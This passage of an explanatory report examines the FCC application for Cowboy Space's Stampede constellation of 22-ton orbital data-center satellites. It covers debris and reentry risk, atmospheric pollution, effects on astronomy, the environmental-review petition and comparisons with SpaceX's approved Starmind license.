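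A 20-ton satellite with a rocket engine, pressure tanks and five racks of computers would probably leave many more than seven fragments. Stainless steel also melts at about 1,400°C, more than twice aluminum's melting point. DarkSky International and its co-petitioners cite research finding that around 40% of a satellite's mass can survive reentry, which would be 8 to 10 tons for one of Cowboy Space's. If 50 half-meter fragments survived, the risk of a casualty would be about 1 in 1,300 per reentry, or about 16 casualties over 20,000 uncontrolled reentries.

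China let four objects of this size fall back to Earth uncontrolled between 2020 and 2022. They were the core stages of Long March 5B rockets, each weighing about 20 tons. Pieces of the first appear to have landed in villages in Ivory Coast.

Cowboy Space could avoid most of this danger by steering each satellite into a remote part of the ocean. It would have to slow the satellite enough for its path to dip to about 50 kilometers, where the air is thick enough to bring the satellite down at a chosen place. The table gives the propellant needed for a satellite that weighs 22 tons after the burn.

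| Altitude | Change in speed | Methane and oxygen | Hydrazine | Unheated ammonia gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 km | 183 m/s | 1.2 t | 1.9 t | 4.4 t |
| 850 km | 221 m/s | 1.4 t | 2.3 t | 5.4 t |
| 1,000 km | 257 m/s | 1.6 t | 2.7 t | 6.5 t |

Methane and oxygen would need the least mass, but liquid oxygen slowly boils away and would be difficult to keep cold for five years beside a megawatt of computers. Hydrazine stores well but is toxic. Ammonia is already on board as the coolant, and heating it electrically would cut the amount needed by more than half. The satellite would then need enough thrust to finish its last burn in much less than one orbit, or it could miss the target area, but too much thrust could tear off the wings.

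The lighter of the earlier mass estimates left only 1 to 6 tons to spare, so even two tons of propellant is a lot for this design. The public accounts of the application do not show whether Cowboy Space plans a controlled descent. Starcloud will attempt one where practical but won't rely on it, and says it will design its satellites so that nothing dangerous reaches the ground. Such a design is much less plausible for a steel rocket stage.

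Replacing 4,000 satellites a year would also mean 11 controlled descents a day, each requiring warnings to ships and aircraft. Space agencies sank about 260 spacecraft in the remote South Pacific between 1971 and 2016, a total Stampede would match in 24 days. The International Maritime Organization has documented concerns about toxic substances, litter and seabed damage from falling rocket parts.

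### Metal and soot in the upper atmosphere

A controlled descent protects people on the ground but doesn't reduce the amount of metal that vaporizes on the way down. If 4,000 satellites of 22 tons came down each year and 60% of their mass burned up, they would release about 53,000 tons into the upper atmosphere annually. Meteoroids bring in roughly 12,000 tons a year, by one widely used estimate. At Falcon 9's record launch pace, Stampede would release about 2,200 tons a year.

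Scientists are most concerned about aluminum, which forms fine particles of aluminum oxide, or alumina, as it burns. These particles can reflect sunlight and help destroy ozone. Murphy and colleagues found metals from spacecraft in particles they sampled in the stratosphere in 2023, so reentries already leave a measurable trace. Another team recently measured a cloud of lithium from a single Falcon 9 upper stage.

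In the most relevant simulation, published in 2025, Maloney and colleagues modeled 10,000 tons of alumina a year and found temperature changes of up to 1.5°C in parts of the upper atmosphere, along with weaker winds around the South Pole. At full size, Stampede would release that much alumina each year if aluminum made up only a tenth of the material that burned. Much of each satellite would be steel, so Stampede would also release large amounts of iron, chromium and nickel, whose effects at this scale are less well understood.

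Launches add soot, which absorbs sunlight and warms the stratosphere. DarkSky International and the other groups cite a 2010 study which found that soot from 1,000 launches a year by rockets burning hydrocarbon fuel would, after a decade, disturb the planet's energy balance about as much as ordinary air travel does. Stampede would need four times as many launches. Methane probably makes less soot than the kerosene many rockets burn, but how much less is uncertain.

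SpaceX cites two European Space Agency studies that found the effects of reentry negligible compared with those of other human activities. It also cites a 2022 US government report that put the effect of launches on ozone at much less than 0.1%. Those findings are based on far less traffic than orbital data centers would create, so they are weak support for a constellation of this size. SpaceX says gaps remain in the science and plans to start with fewer satellites while it measures the effects. The same approach would make sense for Stampede.

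### Why astronomers would notice

Satellites are visible when they are in sunlight and the observer is in darkness. At 850 kilometers, a satellite directly overhead stays lit until the Sun is 28 degrees below the observer's horizon. Astronomers count the sky as fully dark at 18 degrees, so the satellite can still be visible after that point. Dawn-dusk orbits make this problem worse in the evening and early morning because they keep the whole fleet near the line between day and night.

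If the orbits faced the Sun squarely, about 2,800 of the 20,000 satellites would be above an observer's horizon when the Sun was 12 degrees below it. None would be higher than about 25 degrees, and near the equator all would be out of sight about two hours after sunset. But for part of the year, the orbits tilt toward the night side. If the satellites crossed the equator northbound at dusk, in June they would pass overhead in central Chile when the Sun was 15 degrees below the horizon and the sky was almost fully dark. Chile has many of the world's largest telescopes, including the one at the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory.

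Astronomers on the ground can search close to the Sun only during twilight. Some asteroids that could hit Earth spend most of their time in that part of the sky. The American Astronomical Society told the FCC that a massive deployment of orbital data centers would "blind us to incoming hazardous asteroids".

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where lower numbers are brighter and a difference of five is a factor of 100. The faintest stars visible to the naked eye are around magnitude 6. SpaceX is aiming for magnitude 7 for its data centers, the limit that astronomical organizations recommend. A white rocket stage 25 meters long at 850 kilometers would be around magnitude 1, comparable to some of the brightest stars and about 250 times brighter than magnitude 7. In 2022, AST SpaceMobile's BlueWalker 3, with an antenna of only 64 square meters, reached magnitude 0.4 from a lower orbit.

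Stampede's solar wings might not be as bright as their size suggests. They would face the Sun, so people on the night side would mostly see them from behind or nearly edge-on. The stage is harder to dim. If Cowboy Space uses its skin as a radiator, the skin needs a coating that reflects sunlight, and darkening it for astronomers would make it absorb more heat. SpaceX is considering adding shades and turning some surfaces away from observers. These measures could also help Stampede, but they would add mass or reduce power.

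Cowboy Space's application has two sentences on brightness, according to DarkSky International and the other groups. The company promises to design and operate its satellites "to minimize potential impact on the astronomy community" and to reduce their reflectivity, but gives no target. The FCC declined in July to adopt rules on brightness, but encouraged applicants to contact the National Science Foundation.

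The best-known simulations are the American Astronomical Society's preliminary ones of SpaceX's million satellites. Tens of thousands would be easily visible to the naked eye, and they would outnumber the visible stars in much of the world for much of the night and year. Stampede would be a fiftieth of that size, but the results can't simply be scaled down, because about half of the satellites in SpaceX's representative layout would stay within about 30 degrees of the equator. A reasonable guess for Stampede at full size is hundreds of bright satellites at a time.

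Satellites would also interfere with telescopes in orbit. A 2025 study in *Nature* found that planned constellations could spoil a third of the Hubble Space Telescope's images and as many as 92% of those from some other space telescopes. Each Stampede satellite would radiate about a megawatt of infrared light, which infrared telescopes could detect even when the satellite was in Earth's shadow. SpaceX notes that no widely accepted limits exist for this kind of light.

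### The petition for an environmental review

On 8 July 2026, DarkSky International, Environment America and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility asked the FCC to study the environmental effects of all the proposed orbital data centers together before licensing any of them. In their petition, published by the legal group Earthjustice, they request a programmatic environmental impact statement, which is a single review of related projects under the National Environmental Policy Act. If the FCC refuses, the groups want it to treat the petition as a request to deny each application until the FCC has complied with the law.

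Since 1986, the FCC has presumed that most of its licenses have no significant environmental effect. DarkSky International and the other groups argue that this presumption can't cover more than a million satellites. They cite *Kleppe v. Sierra Club*, a 1976 case in which the Supreme Court said that an agency must consider related proposals together if they are pending at the same time and their effects add up. They also cite a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that the FCC had not explained why the presumption was still appropriate for large constellations.

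SpaceX had already argued the opposite in March, in reply to earlier comments on its own application. It says NEPA doesn't cover satellites because they operate in space, and the law excludes actions whose effects are entirely outside US jurisdiction. Even if the law applied, SpaceX argues, opponents would have to show extraordinary circumstances to overcome the FCC's presumption that no review is needed. In 2024, a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's decision not to require a review of an earlier group of Starlink satellites, including their brightness and the alumina they release. SpaceX adds that the FAA already reviews the effects of launches.

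The argument about jurisdiction is the weaker part of SpaceX's case. The exclusion applies only if all the effects are outside US jurisdiction, and reflected light, falling fragments and ozone loss could all affect the United States. But the FCC sides with SpaceX, and in 2025 it proposed excluding space operations from these reviews.

SpaceX's argument from past rulings is stronger, but it may help Cowboy Space less. The court in 2024 accepted the FCC's view partly because SpaceX had worked with astronomers to make its satellites darker, and Cowboy Space has no such record. The earlier cases also involved thousands of much smaller satellites. Even so, the petitioners would struggle to win a lawsuit if the FCC turned them down, because the Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to give agencies substantial deference over what an environmental review must cover.

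## How the FCC has handled this and rival applications

By early December 2026, the FCC had not ruled on Cowboy Space's application for Stampede. The only constellation of orbital data centers it had approved was SpaceX's, on 25 November, and that order is the best guide to what Cowboy Space can expect. Most of the order is encouraging for the company. The main exception is that the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only below 600 kilometers, and the lowest Stampede satellites would fly at 700 kilometers.

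### The Stampede proceeding so far

The FCC accepted Cowboy Space's application for filing on 12 June, 32 days after receiving it. It had accepted SpaceX's after five days. In its notice, the FCC warned that how it handled an application might depend on how it handled another "earlier in the queue". SpaceX, Starcloud and Blue Origin had all applied before Cowboy Space.

On 18 June, Yaffe and two outside lawyers met Commissioner Olivia Trusty and her staff, and separately met two senior aides to Commissioner Anna Gomez. The FCC allows such private meetings if the company then files a public summary, which Yaffe did on 23 June, with the slides attached. The two commissioners may never vote on Stampede, because the FCC's Space Bureau usually decides such applications itself, as it did for SpaceX. But anyone who loses at the bureau can ask the full commission to review the decision.

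Acceptance also opened the application to public comment. An FCC (2026) notice on SpaceX's application gave outsiders 30 days to object, the company 10 days to respond, and the objectors another week to reply. On the same schedule, the exchange over Stampede would have ended on 30 July.

On 8 July, three nonprofits, DarkSky International, Environment America and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, petitioned for an environmental review of all the proposed orbital data centers, including Stampede. The Secure World Foundation, also a nonprofit, commented on 10 July. SpaceX also had to answer two satellite operators, Amazon and Viasat.

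### The question about size

On 28 August, three and a half months after Cowboy Space applied, the FCC wrote to ask how large the satellites would be, SatNews reported. In October the company said they would measure 132 by 73 meters. SpaceX's satellites would be 70 to 75 meters long, according to Szondy.

The FCC needs the size because it affects almost every safety calculation. The 3% annual chance of a collision for a dead satellite at 850 kilometers is based on an average exposed area of 2,000 square meters as it tumbles. If the hardware filled the 132-by-73-meter rectangle, the average would be half that area, about 4,800 square meters, and the chance would be about 7%. The satellite would then reach the FCC's limit of 1 in 1,000 in five days instead of 12.

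Besides the outer dimensions, the FCC would therefore need the area of the wings and radiators, the satellite's mass, and its size if the wings failed to open. Some of these depend on the rocket, because its upper stage is the satellite's body. Cowboy Space had only "started to provide details" of the rocket in October, according to Aviation Week's *Cowboy Space Details 'Big Iron' Launcher Plans*.

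### Stampede beside its rivals

| Company | Satellites | Altitude | Power per satellite | Mass per satellite | Filed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Starmind) | up to 1,000,000 | 500–2,000 km requested, 500–1,002 km approved | about 250 kW | about 2.5 t | 30 January 2026 | Approved in part |
| Orbital Compute | 100,000 | – | about 100 kW | – | – | Not approved |
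| Starcloud | 88,000 | 600–850 km | about 200 kW | about 3 t | early 2026 | Not approved |
| Blue Origin (Project Sunrise) | 51,600 | 500–1,800 km | – | – | 19 March 2026 | Not approved |
| Cowboy Space (Stampede) | up to 20,000 | 700–1,000 km | 1 MW | 20–25 t | 11 May 2026 | Not approved |

The SpaceX mass comes from Musk's claim of 10,000 tons per gigawatt. Starcloud's figures come from its chief executive and describe a planned spacecraft, Starcloud-3, which may differ from what the company launches.

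Stampede would have the fewest satellites but not the least power. At full size it would supply 20 gigawatts, compared with 250 for SpaceX, about 18 for Starcloud and 10 for Orbital Compute. It would also put 400,000 to 500,000 tons into orbit, compared with about 260,000 for Starcloud, because each satellite would be seven or eight times as heavy.

Stampede's lower number of satellites should not earn it easier treatment on debris, because heavier satellites leave more debris when they collide. If every satellite just met the limit of a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a large object, Stampede would have 20 collisions and Starcloud 88. By NASA's breakup model, each collision would produce about 9,000 pieces larger than 10 centimeters from one of Stampede's 22-ton satellites, and about 2,000 from one of Starcloud's three-ton satellites. Either fleet would therefore produce about 180,000 pieces.

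The table does not include every competitor. The Secure World Foundation counts nine companies with plans for orbital data centers, five of them American (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*).

### What the FCC approved for SpaceX

The SpaceX order is only 14 pages long (Boucher, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*). It authorizes up to one million satellites in six groups of orbits between 500 and 1,002 kilometers. SpaceX had asked for orbits up to 2,000 kilometers, but the representative layout it later gave the FCC went no higher than 1,002, so the narrower range may be SpaceX's own plan rather than a refusal by the FCC.

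SpaceX may use radio only for backup and emergency control. It must coordinate with existing and future fixed-satellite operators in the same bands, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. It can't claim protection from interference, and if someone documents that a transmission is causing harm, SpaceX must stop it immediately and not resume until it has fixed the problem.

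SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive both the bond and the deployment deadlines. Under the July rules it needs no bond, but it did not escape deadlines:

- one working satellite by 25 November 2033
- 100,000 satellites by 25 November 2035
- 500,000 by 25 November 2038
- all one million by 25 November 2040

These are the July order's standard deadlines. If SpaceX misses one, it loses permission for any satellites it has not launched, but it doesn't have to launch all one million.

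SpaceX is likely to fall behind schedule. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared at three sites. If each carried 100 tons, or 40 satellites, SpaceX could launch about 5,800 satellites a year. Even if every flight carried Starmind satellites from the day of the grant, SpaceX would have launched about 52,000 by the 2035 deadline, roughly half the number required. Canales, who used to work at Viasat, expects SpaceX to launch a pilot fleet at most.

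The license runs for 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. The company must also report every January and July how many satellites it has launched and how many it has removed from service, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*.

The FCC left two debris questions open. It accepted SpaceX's debris plan only below 600 kilometers, although Canales notes that SpaceX's layout puts nearly all the satellites above that height. It also put off deciding whether SpaceX could move some dead satellites to high orbits, or into orbit around the Sun, instead of bringing them down. SpaceX will therefore probably be able to start in its lowest orbits but need the FCC to accept a further plan before it fills the others.

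### How the FCC answered the objections

Viasat, the American Astronomical Society and Amazon's satellite subsidiary, Kuiper Systems, petitioned the FCC to deny SpaceX's application. They raised concerns about debris, collisions and harm to astronomy (EconoTimes, *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute*, 2026). The FCC denied all three petitions.

The FCC said that the environmental objections and the concerns about astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, and it declined to carry out an environmental review. The astronomers answered that no other licensing agency can take their concerns into account. This is a strong reply, because it means that nobody in the US government decides how bright a private satellite may be. The FCC also said that it was not its role to judge whether orbital data centers are commercially viable.

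The FCC found that the project could attract investment and support American leadership in AI. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, also welcomed "competitor constellations" when he announced the decision, which suggests that he does not want to give SpaceX a monopoly.

The losing petitioners have 30 days, until late December, to ask the bureau to reconsider the decision or the full commission to review it. A court challenge could follow.

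### What carries over to Stampede

Cowboy Space wants to use the same radio bands as SpaceX, for the same purpose and on the same unprotected basis. SpaceX told the FCC that normally none of its satellites would be transmitting by radio at any given time. Cowboy Space expects to use radio a little more, because it also plans to transmit just after launch and during changes of orbit. But it would have only a fiftieth as many satellites, so this part of its application should still be easy.

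The bond and the processing round should also cause little trouble. The FCC applied its new terms to SpaceX's application, which was already pending when the FCC adopted them, so it will probably do the same for Stampede. The request to drop deadlines altogether now looks likely to fail. SpaceX made the same request when it had more than 11,000 satellites in orbit as evidence that it builds what it proposes, and the FCC still gave it four deadlines.

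Cowboy Space can make the same public-interest argument about AI as SpaceX, which the FCC has already accepted once. If the FCC keeps its current view of its own powers, it won't refuse Cowboy Space a license over its unfinished rocket, small funding, or vague plans for dimming the satellites. The FCC is also unlikely to grant the nonprofits' petition for a joint environmental review, though they could go to court.

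The debris findings are much harder to apply to Cowboy Space, because they depend on the particular satellite and its operator. SpaceX had more than 20,000 satellite-years of operating experience, while Cowboy Space had one satellite in orbit and about two months of experience by early December. The FCC does license newcomers. Its *Actions Taken* (2026) records that Logos Space Services, which plans a communications constellation, received a license in January, although the FCC granted only part of its request, deferred part and denied part.

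Untested hardware doesn't rule out approval either. In January the FCC approved 7,500 more second-generation Starlink satellites while acknowledging that the upgraded design remained "untested on orbit", according to Advanced Television's *FCC approves extra 7,500 Starlink satellites* (2026). It put off a decision on the other 14,988 that SpaceX wanted, including those above 600 kilometers. If the FCC approved a third of Stampede in the same way, Cowboy Space could launch about 6,700 satellites. That is eight times as many as Falcon 9's record launch rate could sustain, so the cut would have almost no practical effect on the company.

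### The problem above 600 kilometers

The FCC has therefore twice in one year withheld approval for orbits above 600 kilometers from SpaceX, the world's most experienced satellite operator. For SpaceX, the November limit is mostly a delay, because it can begin in lower orbits and use the results to argue for higher ones. Cowboy Space's application includes no orbits below 600 kilometers, so the same limit would keep it from deploying any of its 20,000 satellites, even with a license.

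SpaceX's plans for its higher orbits may have depended partly on leaving some dead satellites in space, which the FCC has not yet decided whether to allow. Cowboy Space has promised to follow the ordinary rule and bring its satellites down within five years of the end of their missions. A conventional plan like this, with enough propellant for a controlled descent, might succeed where SpaceX's did not. But the company would have to supply the numbers, and in July the Secure World Foundation complained that the application still had none.

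Cowboy Space may eventually want the exemption that SpaceX requested. Its steel stages are unlikely to burn up completely on reentry, and moving them above 2,000 kilometers instead would avoid the risk of debris hitting people. Raising them from 850 kilometers would take a change in speed of about 530 meters a second, more than twice what a controlled descent needs. If the constellation reached full size, this would also leave hundreds of thousands of tons of hardware in orbit permanently.

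A simpler solution would be to add an orbit just below 600 kilometers for the first few satellites. They would lose little sunlight, since the longest eclipse at 550 kilometers is only about three minutes longer than at 700. By the same rough model, a dead satellite with open wings would fall from 600 kilometers in a little over a year, rather than six years from 700. With its wings closed it would take about 30 years, so the FCC would still want evidence that they open reliably. Changing the orbits would probably mean another round of public comment, which the company has time for.

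The FCC could also grant a license now and leave the debris plan for later, as its July order allows. The plan would be due at least six months before assembly, so a launch in December 2028 would require a nearly final design by about mid-2028.

### Sharing the orbits and the radio bands

Stampede's band lies entirely within SpaceX's approved range of 500 to 1,002 kilometers, but the two fleets might overlap in only part of it, because the FCC approved six separate groups of orbits rather than every altitude in that range. If these groups match SpaceX's representative layout, they would leave a gap between 744 and 946 kilometers that covers about two-thirds of Stampede's band. The FCC could avoid most of the overlap by confining Stampede to that gap, though it contains old debris.

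SpaceX's duty to coordinate with future operators covers only radio use and applies only to operators of fixed-satellite services. Cowboy Space's Stampede would offer customers no radio service, so it isn't clear that the duty would apply to it. As the later applicant, Cowboy Space bears more of the burden of avoiding physical conflicts, because it has to show the FCC how it would operate safely near satellites that others already have or plan, which now include SpaceX's licensed fleet.

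Boucher points out that some of SpaceX's satellites would fly close to Canadian ones. Stampede would also fly close to foreign radar satellites, which often use dawn-dusk orbits too because they need a lot of power. Canada's Radarsat-2 is in one at about 800 kilometers, inside the band Cowboy Space wants, and Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites are at about 693 kilometers, just below it.

Neither SpaceX nor Cowboy Space could demand protection from the other's radio signals. That hardly matters on an ordinary day, when almost none of the satellites would be transmitting, but a severe solar storm could disturb many satellites in both fleets and push them onto the same backup channels at once. SpaceX warned the FCC that extra restrictions on emergency radio could cause it to lose satellites. A 22-ton Stampede satellite would face the same risk if its operators had to stop transmitting while its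 lasers were down. The two companies would do well to agree in advance on who uses which channels.

### When a decision might come

The FCC says it is still reviewing the other orbital data center proposals and will decide them under its regular procedures. It approved SpaceX's constellation 294 days after accepting the application. At that pace, it would decide on Cowboy Space's Stampede in early April 2027. Logos waited 15 months from filing, and the same wait would put the Stampede decision in August 2027.

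Either date would be more than a year before Big Iron's planned first flight, so the FCC is unlikely to delay the company. An early license would help Cowboy Space raise money, but it would also bring forward the company's deadlines, which run from the date of the grant. If the FCC granted the license in April 2027, the company would need one working satellite by April 2034 and 2,000 by April 2036.
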